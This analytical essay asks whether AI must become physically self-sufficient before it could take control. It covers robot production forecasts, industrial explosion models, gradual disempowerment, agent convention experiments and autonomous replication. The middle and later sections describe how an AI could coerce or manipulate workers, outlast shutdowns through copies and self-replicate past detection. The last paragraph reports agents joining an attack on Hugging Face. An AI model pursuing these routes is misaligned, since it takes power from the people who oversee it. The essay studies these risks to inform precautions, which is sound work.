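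The lower row is closer to the present. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months. Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000 shipped in the first half of 2026, with over 50,000 expected for the year (The Standard, *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*, 2026). Another firm counted about 19,100 for the same half-year (WAM, *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says*, 2026). The head of a Chinese industry body put the figure at more than 40,000 for China alone (Liao, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, 2026). Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as a humanoid. Unitree, which makes robots with legs, objects to its rival Agibot counting robots on wheels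 (El Diario Web, *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año*, 2026).

All these counts include many robots that do little useful work. In Counterpoint's breakdown, as reported by El Diario Web, a third of the robots went to entertainment and 27 percent to research and collecting training data. Manufacturing took 12.8 percent and logistics 4.9 percent, together fewer than 4,000 robots in six months. The firm that WAM cites put industrial and commercial uses above 70 percent, but it may count robots that greet visitors at trade fairs as commercial.

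The doubling calculation also leaves out the supply of parts. Every major joint of a humanoid needs a reducer, a set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. Denain and Rivière calculate that if humanoid makers bought the world's entire output of certain reducers, they could build only about 500,000 robots a year. That is about 30 times as many humanoids as were built in 2025, or five doublings. Reducer makers can expand, since the work doesn't require the extreme precision of chipmaking, but each expansion takes time. A new robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West.

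How long robots last matters much more once growth stops. While output doubles every year, half of all the robots ever made are less than a year old, so it makes little difference to the total whether they last two years or ten. When output levels off at 100 million a year, the workforce is 100 million if robots last one year and a billion if they last ten.

Denain and Rivière also consider a scenario in which robots suddenly become useful enough at the end of 2027 to create enormous demand. They assume that people still run the factories. To them, output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 seems clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million plausible. To reach the higher range, output would have to double roughly every seven months from 2025. The yearly doubling in the example is therefore physically plausible, but this scenario assumes the leap in ability that Lee doubts will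 come soon. The firm WAM cites, which doesn't assume such a leap, predicts half a million a year by 2030. From the firm's figure for 2026, output would double about every 16 months, and at that pace it would reach 100 million a year in about 2040.

Most factory robots are arms bolted in place, not humanoids. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) reports in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025. IFR's *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026) reports almost 250,000 new service robots for professional use. These machines make AI's supply chain less dependent on human physical labor, but most need people to install and repair them.

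### How few people would be enough

AI could come close to self-sufficiency and still need some people. Cotra asked Lee to imagine people who wear cameras and earpieces and do whatever physical work an AI tells them to. They wouldn't need expertise, because the AI would have it. Lee thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, although he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

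Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people AI would need to keep itself running. Cotra finds it plausible that an AI population of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, only thousands of them human. Lee thinks it would need more like tens of millions of people, because the tasks are so scattered. He points out that if a thousand bodies were enough, robots that broke down every week would do, since AI could constantly repair or replace them.

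Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI, and Lee did not object. Going from 20 million people to 2,000 would mean halving the number more than 13 times. Assembling the robots may not be the hard part, since Denain and Rivière estimate that factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need only 40,000 to 120,000 operating staff, most without highly advanced skills. Their estimate excludes the miners, chipmakers and electricians who supply those factories, and nobody has published a reliable count of them.

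Cotra thinks the number of people AI would need matters because a few thousand might be easy to coerce or recruit, so AI might take control before it was self-sufficient.

In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra later set out a three-stage scale for any industry. An industry reaches "adequacy" when machines could produce at least something if all the people left. Farming has not reached it. Tractors and harvesters multiply what a farmer can grow, but without people output would fall to zero. At "parity", losing the AI systems would reduce output more than losing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner can now only weaken a strong program's play.

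Cotra applies this scale to AI research and to AI production, meaning everything from power plants to chip factories. She thinks adequacy in research is very close and may already have passed unnoticed, since no company would hand its research to AI that could barely do it. She expects parity a couple of years after adequacy, and supremacy within another year, because AI would then be doing the work of millions of researchers. The resulting systems would learn physical skills from far less data, so automating production would mostly require building enough robots and deploying AI in enough places. She argues that at production supremacy, AI would be well past bare self-sufficiency and could trivially take over the world if that were its goal.

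In this sequence, AI research gets far ahead of people while people still repair the power lines. So Cotra does not accept the causal claim, even though she has done more than most to define independence from people. Her forecast for production also depends heavily on her forecast for research. If AI speeds up AI research no more than it did in 2026, engineers will have to solve the problems of hands, wear and scattered tasks at closer to the pace Lee expects.

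### A robot economy that expands itself

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes three stages that could follow. In the first, AI directs human workers and makes them much more productive, as with Cotra's earpieces. In the second, robots replace those workers, and the factories and robots together can build a copy of themselves about once a year. The third stage is nanotechnology, with machines that copy themselves in days or weeks.

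They expect growth to speed up as robot makers gain experience, with the growth rate doubling after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. Suppose it takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each. The next three would take six months each, and the three after that three months each. The total time approaches six years, so the number of robots would become infinite in finite time, like the computing speed in Chalmers's example.

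Physical limits would apply long before that. A reader of their article pointed out that a solar-powered factory needs a certain amount of energy to copy itself. If a solar panel takes a year to produce the energy used to make it, and all its energy goes into making more panels, the number of panels can't double faster than about every eight months. Better panels could shorten this time, but no amount of intelligence could reduce it to zero.

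Binder estimates the speed from United States government tables of what each industry buys from every other and how much equipment it owns. He used von Neumann's method for calculating the fastest rate at which an economy can grow by reinvesting everything it makes. His model covered 402 industries, with robots and computers replacing the workers. He kept the production methods of 2017 and assumed no new inventions. Output in the model still doubled roughly every year, or in well under two years once he included the time it takes to build factories.

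Growth would be much faster than today because an economy that can manufacture its workers could reinvest more of its output. A rich economy now consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, and building many more factories makes little sense when there is nobody to staff them. If an economy that made its own workers reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months. The cost of the robots hardly matters, since Binder calculates in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of $30-an-hour labour would pay for itself in six weeks. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* includes better production methods and estimates a doubling time of four to eight months.

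The change would start more slowly, because today's economy has few robots and too few of the machine tools that make them. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time and two years the second. He also thinks more people might work in factories during the early boom.

Economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek also find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth, but that automating research alone might not. This supports a limited version of the causal claim, since an explosion in output of physical goods may have to wait until machines can do nearly all the physical work. It doesn't support the claim for a takeoff in AI ability, which could happen on chips that people made.

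One reader of Binder's first article asked who would buy all the goods if people remained in control. Another answered that countries might build factories and weapons to keep up with their rivals, so growth wouldn't need more shoppers. Oil supply is a more concrete objection, since cheap reserves would run out once the economy had grown several times over. Binder replies that switching to solar and nuclear power would slow growth, so that the economy doubled in closer to two years.

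Advanced chips are a more serious problem for Binder's calculation. One reader doubted that the industry could double its output of them every year, however much money it spent. Binder replied that chips make up a small part of the equipment a growing economy needs, but he admitted that he hadn't examined them in detail and a larger category in his tables might hide the bottleneck. Their small share of the cost is not very reassuring, because even a cheap component can stop everything if nobody can make enough of it, as with the imported parts in NASA's lunar factory. Robots might be able to use less advanced chips, which are easier to produce in quantity, but they would probably need more of them and more power.

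A commenter on Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder accepted that Binder's analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible, but thought it showed very little about how likely one is. That seems right, because Binder assumes AI can already do all the work, including the repairs and scattered jobs that Lee expects people to keep doing for decades.

Binder considers what would happen if people still had to do 5 percent of the tasks in production. As with research when people keep that share, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. He expects someone to automate the remaining tasks by then. Until that happened, an economy 20 times its present size would still stop if its human workers died.

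## Taking control while still dependent on people

A ruling class can depend entirely on its workers and still give them no say in government. AI that needed people to repair its power lines might likewise decide what those people did, unless they could stop it by refusing to work.

### Surviving alone and holding power

Self-sufficiency matters most for the risk of human extinction. AI systems that killed everyone before they could maintain themselves would soon fail too. As Cotra puts it, "they would be taking themselves down with us". An AI whose aims take many years to achieve would therefore have a reason to keep people alive until robots could replace them.

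This reason protects people only from systems that plan ahead and judge their own needs correctly. An AI might have an aim that doesn't require it to survive, or it might wrongly believe that its robots could cope without people. People might also use AI to make a weapon that kills far more people than they intended.

The argument also applies only to as many people as the machines need. If that number were 20 million, in line with Cotra's guess for today's AI, it would be about 0.25 percent of the world's population. Those workers would need farmers, doctors and many others to support them. In a debate with Cotra, Lee did not rule out that AI would need hundreds of millions of people, but that would still leave out most of humanity.

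Control doesn't require self-sufficiency. Cotra finds it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control of it while people still did key physical tasks. She adds that AI might become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what it needs, perhaps in secret. In that case AI would control at least some people before it became self-sufficient, whereas the control claim assumes that self-sufficiency comes first.

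Cotra therefore warns against waiting for a self-sufficient AI population before taking precautions. She also suggests that developers could watch for an AI trying to make itself less dependent on people, since an AI that tried to take over early would probably do this.

No AI has ever controlled a society, so this argument is about what could happen. Cotra concedes that it is unclear what would count as a takeover, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines people as permanently disempowered if they have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilization and have no realistic way to get it back. They might still be numerous and rich, and their parliaments might still meet. By this definition, people who can cut off an AI's electricity, and could realistically bring themselves to do it, have not permanently lost control.

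### Why people might work for an AI

Payment is the simplest way for an AI to get physical work done, because the workers don't have to support its aims or even know about them. A technician who replaces a broken server is paid to follow a work order, and rarely knows who decided to replace it. An AI that controlled a company's accounts could employ people the same way. An AI can't legally own a business or a bank account, so it would need the company's directors to go along with it, which they might do because its decisions made them money.

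Persuasion matters more for people whose cooperation an AI can't openly buy, such as officials and safety inspectors. At first, it may not require deception. If an AI's advice is nearly always right, people do worse by ignoring it, and they stop checking it. They could then accept a recommendation that serves the AI's own ends. Vinge's prisoner relies on this to escape by giving helpful advice.

To coerce people, an AI needs some way to harm them, such as knowing a secret or controlling equipment they need. Coercion is also risky, because a threat reveals the AI's hostility and the victim may report it. Threatening a few isolated people is much easier than threatening a workforce of millions, so coercion would be more practical if AI needed only the few thousand people that Cotra imagines.

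People may also keep a system running because they can't easily do without it. Kurzweil said in 2005 that civilization would stop functioning without its software. An AI in this position doesn't have to pay, persuade or threaten anyone, because its users have their own reasons to maintain it.

Kings combined these methods. A king took grain from farmers to feed his soldiers, and the soldiers made the farmers hand it over. He depended on both groups, but a farmer who refused faced the soldiers alone. Soldiers who wanted to rebel first had to find out whether the others would join them. An AI without robots could try to use some people to control others in the same way. But a king usually began with soldiers and a recognized right to rule, whereas an AI would have to recruit its first followers while its owners could still switch it off.

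### Whether people could cut off the supplies

Turing's suggestion of turning off the power at strategic moments is still the main argument that an AI couldn't take control while dependent on people. In principle, the argument is very strong. According to Planned Obsolescence, farming and every other major part of the economy would still produce nothing without people, so people as a whole could stop any AI that exists today.

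Hendrik Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, makes a related argument in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026). He defines a system's control as the set of actions it is both permitted and able to take. A system that can neither act nor communicate can't affect anything, however intelligent it is.

Luuk used a simulation to test how much the need for permission matters. In it, agents make progress by trying out ideas. More intelligent agents choose better ideas to test, but each test takes the same time for every agent. When tests were quick, a superintelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When 10 of the 100 ideas also needed slow outside approval, it was only 2.8 times as fast. As in Amdahl's law, a fixed delay slows the faster agent proportionally more. For example, if the ordinary agent needed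 86 days without approvals and the superintelligent agent needed 10, adding 32 days of waiting to each would reduce the speed advantage from 8.6 times to about 2.8 times.

But this simulation represents approval only as a delay. A real system might persuade the person who grants it, find someone more willing, or act without permission. Luuk counts hacking and coercion as ways for a system to enlarge its control, so his results support strict limits on what AI may do but can't show that the limits would hold. He also expects such limits to work less well where everything happens on computers.

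How much power suppliers have depends on what they supply.

| What people could withhold | When AI would be affected | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | At once | The companies that run the data centres |
| Electricity | Within minutes or days, depending on backup power | Utilities or operators at every site |
| Repairs | Over weeks or months | Technicians at every site |
| New chips | Over years, because existing chips keep working | A few companies, such as TSMC and ASML |

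Cutting the electricity works much faster than withholding chips, but an AI with copies in many places would survive unless every site lost power. If ten operators each independently had an 80 percent chance of agreeing to shut down, all ten would agree only about 11 percent of the time. But each decision would affect the others. A visible disaster might convince all ten at once, or each might wait for someone else to go first.

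But if AI needs something from all ten suppliers and can't replace any of them, a single refusal is enough to stop it. Advanced chips are closer to this case, while electricity is closer to one where any supplier will do.

Hosting is probably the strongest means of control today, because it takes effect immediately and a few companies host most of the leading models. It fails for open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can copy and run. It also fails if the host doesn't notice a problem or makes too much money from the system to stop it.

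### Dependence in both directions

Even if suppliers could act together to shut AI down, they might not be able to bear the consequences. Planned Obsolescence notes that the share of output lost by removing people and the share lost by removing machines don't have to add up to 100 percent. Farms need people, but their output would also fall by well over 90 percent without machines. If AI became as important to hospitals, food distribution and payments as machines are to farms, shutting it down could kill many people.

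The outcome of such a standoff might depend on which side could hold out longer. An AI without electricity stops almost immediately, but someone can restart a stored copy years later. A city without food deliveries can last a few weeks at most. While the AI is stopped, though, it can't bargain, and people can use the time to repair their own systems.

*We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, a forum post about AI that copies itself from computer to computer, applies this argument to the internet. It claims that people couldn't get rid of such an AI by shutting down the internet, because the world's logistics depend on the internet and cities would eventually starve. That may be true of a long worldwide shutdown, but governments have cut off most of a country's internet access for days or weeks without causing famine, so a short or local shutdown might be bearable.

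The farm example leaves out that people may depend on AI in general without depending on any one system. A hospital that distrusts its current model can switch to a competitor's. This makes a takeover by one system much harder, provided that the alternatives work and don't cooperate with the system they would replace. Keeping some staff who can do the work without AI also helps, because it makes a threat to switch the AI off more believable.

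British rule in India shows how much power rulers can give people by depending on them, and how hard that power can be to use. The British relied on Indian soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, who vastly outnumbered them. In 1920 Mohandas Gandhi began a campaign asking Indians to withdraw their cooperation, but Britain did not leave until 1947, and the Second World War was a major reason it left. An AI in control might have the same weakness for decades, but it might also use that time to replace the people it needed, which no colonial government could do.

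### Handing over decisions

A takeover might happen without a standoff. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe "gradual disempowerment", in which people hand over more and more to AI until they can't take it back. This can happen without any AI seeking power.

The argument is that governments and economies serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy and, less obviously, because these systems need people to function. A government that relies on its citizens to pay taxes, fight and staff its offices has to keep them reasonably content, even if it cares little about them. As AI takes over the work and the thinking, this second source of influence weakens, and votes and purchases may not make up for it.

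Competition would keep the process going. A company that insists on human managers may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps slow human commanders may fear a rival with faster ones. Each has a reason to hand over a little more control, even if all would prefer to stop. The changes could also reinforce one another, because economic power shapes culture and politics, which also affect the economy. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative loss of power, in which people grow richer while their influence shrinks, from an absolute one, in which they may become unable to meet their basic needs.

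In this account, people lose influence because society needs them less, which partly supports the control claim. But this can happen without self-sufficient machines. A government might stop needing most of its citizens' work and still need electricians. The electricians would be hard to replace, so they would have considerable power if they organized. Everyone else would have lost the influence that came from their work, and the electricians might not use their power on everyone's behalf.

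People can hand over a decision without losing control of it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that people delegate decisions all the time while keeping the ability to change the goals, the rules and who is in charge. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, similarly says that following an AI's advice does not in itself disempower someone, but can do so if it distorts their picture of reality or leads them to make judgments that don't reflect their own values.

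Delegation may become irreversible without anyone noticing when. If a city lets AI dispatch its ambulances, it can easily go back to human dispatchers in the first year, since they still live nearby and remember the job. After twenty years, there may be nobody who knows how to do it, and the city may have too many calls for human dispatchers to handle. Going back gets a little harder each year, and there may be no year in which the council would see a reason to stop.

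*Who's in Charge?* also predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. Early on, some people would therefore benefit directly from the process that was displacing others, which could make it harder to unite people against it.

### The case against gradual disempowerment

The most detailed criticism, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, questions the economic step. If human work became worthless, people would lose their wages, but some people would still own the companies, land and machines, and by default they would receive the income from AI's work. Even if AI systems earned their own money, governments could take more than half of it in tax and give that to people.

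The critic thinks power would be more likely to end up with a few people than with none. A few dozen people lead the most powerful countries and AI companies. If they had honest AI, it would warn them that they were about to lose control, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. The critic guesses that a future in which everyone loses power, even though AI does what its developers want, is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with harmful aims.

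It also argues that a slow process gives people time to respond, possibly with AI's help, and that handing decisions to AI could be good if the AI had people's interests at heart. A critic in *Gradual Disempowerment*, a LessWrong forum discussion, also asks how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and why voters wouldn't elect a politician who promised to stop starving them.

These objections are strongest for the people at the top. Property gives its owner influence only as long as courts and police enforce it, and in this scenario AI would increasingly do that enforcing too. Shareholders may also have little say in a company they can't understand. Still, if a few people keep control of the machines, AI hasn't taken over, even though most of humanity has lost its influence.

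*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, by one of the paper's authors, replies to another part of the criticism. He argues that even if everyone had a completely loyal AI representative, they might not be able to solve problems that require everyone to cooperate. For example, if several small states were in an arms race, their AI diplomats might negotiate an end to it. But the diplomats might also find cleverer ways of binding themselves to threats, or fear that a complicated agreement would eventually leave their own side powerless. He isn't sure which is more likely, and says it depends on whether cooperation gets easier or harder as everyone becomes more intelligent.

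This uncertainty also affects the argument about supplies. AI may make a joint shutdown easier to arrange if it helps people cooperate, but if it mainly helps them compete, they may be unable to stop even when they all see the danger.

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences makes a different criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He objects that the gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process down, so that society slides toward disaster without serious opposition. He finds this implausible, since people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back.

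Jedlička also thinks people may react before the technology arrives. If enough customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. In the same way, the expectation of a technological singularity could cause a sudden break in society, which he calls a "social singularity". This would be a very different event from Vinge's or Good's, and it would not require machines to be independent or superhuman.

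His criticism makes a smooth decline seem less likely, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. He offers historical parallels as illustrations and doesn't claim that AI will repeat them. Conflict could also speed up the handover, for example if two countries at war each gave AI more authority to try to win.

### Whether a critical mass of agents could take over

Jedlička's movements consist of people, but AI agents in a group can also change one another's behaviour. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) tested whether a committed minority of agents could overturn a convention the rest of the group had adopted.

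The agents played a naming game. In each turn the program picked two agents at random, and each chose a letter from a list. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points; otherwise, both lost 50. The agents usually remembered their last five turns. The instructions didn't mention a larger group, and nothing rewarded the group as a whole for agreeing. Even so, groups of 24 agents usually settled on a single letter within about 15 rounds, and groups of up to 200 also reached agreement.

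To test the influence of minorities, the researchers started with groups that already agreed on one of two letters, then added agents that always chose the other. When these committed agents exceeded a certain share of the group, the whole group switched to their letter. Below that share, both letters stayed in use.

The researchers used groups of 24 agents for three language models and groups of 48 for a fourth. The share needed varied widely.

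| Setting | Committed share needed to change a convention |
|---|---|
| Groups of language models, lowest result | 2% |
| Groups of language models, highest result | 67% |
| Theoretical models | 10–40% |
| Laboratory experiments with people | About 25% |
| Conventions about gender in company leadership | 30–40% |
| Some changes in language and society | As little as 0.3% |

The lowest result, 2 percent, came from the model with groups of 48, where it amounts to a single agent. The highest, 67 percent, came from a model with groups of 24, where it amounts to 16 agents, a majority. Much of the difference depended on which letter the group already used. Each model's agents tended to favour one letter after a few turns, even if they had no preference at the start. A few committed agents could move a group to the favoured letter, but it took many more to move it away. One model's groups abandoned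 the less favoured letter without any committed agents.

The sociologists Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models may have recognized the game from their training data and acted out its known result. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli answer that every model they asked described the game as played with one partner, not in a group. A model that followed a script would also have kept to the established letter when the committed agents arrived. This is a good reply to the objection, although training may still have made the models unusually likely to conform.

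The experiment shows very little about power. Both letters were equally good, so an agent lost nothing by switching once enough others had done so, whereas a bank that gives an AI control of its accounts has a great deal to lose. The researchers programmed the committed agents to stick to their letter, and winning gave those agents no money, computers or authority. No people took part, and the researchers could end the game whenever they liked. They note that they tested only random pairs and single letters, and that more realistic networks and conventions might give different results.

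A group of agents can behave in ways that nobody would predict from testing one alone. If a company uses many copies of the same model to check one another's work, a few faulty or hostile agents might change what all of them accept.

This kind of critical mass also differs from Turing's because the change stops growing once everyone uses the new letter. There is also no reason to expect a fixed number or share of agents to be enough to take control. By Luuk's definition, a million agents that can only answer questions have less control than one agent that can approve payments.

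### Whether agents can keep themselves going

Agents outside any company's control would have to pay for their own computing. *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* therefore treats earning enough to cover that cost as the threshold. If an hour of computing costs a dollar and an agent can reliably earn more than a dollar an hour, it can pay for itself and eventually for copies.

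Whether the copies multiply also depends on how long each one lasts. If a copy earns enough for one new copy every 30 days and runs for 60 days before someone shuts it down, its multiplication factor is 2. If hosting companies find and stop copies after 15 days on average, the factor is 0.5 and the population dies out. People can contain the population without catching every copy at once, as long as they catch them fast enough. The copies would still depend on people for electricity and chips, although the people supplying these might not know that the copies were using them.

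The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests AI models on the component tasks of self-replication, such as obtaining money and computing power. The best models' success rate on these tasks rose from under 5 percent in 2023 to over 60 percent in 2025. The institute cautions that it used simplified test environments and that models would be unlikely to succeed under real conditions. As with the stages of the supply chain, the chance of success shrinks when every step has to work. With a 60 percent chance at each of four steps and no second attempts, an agent would complete all four only about 13 percent of the time.

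Running a business is a more realistic test of the ability to earn money. In January 2026, Cotra said that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 still couldn't, for example, run a vending machine at a profit. She blamed such failures partly on agents' limited ability to learn on the job and to remember things over long periods.

In 2025, Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Claude chose the stock and set the prices, while people from a partner company, Andon Labs, filled the shelves. The first trial lost money, partly because customers talked Claude into discounts. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that newer models with better tools had mostly stopped making weekly losses, but customers could still talk them into bad decisions. The shop is a tiny example of AI directing people's physical work without being self-sufficient. But its customers worked for Anthropic, which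 could have closed it at any time, so the shop doesn't show that an agent could support itself among strangers or against opposition.

Agents can do harm while they still depend on people. In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to a report METR published in August. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers, so the company could stop them without anyone else's agreement, but it did not identify them as the likely attackers until a week after the attack ended.
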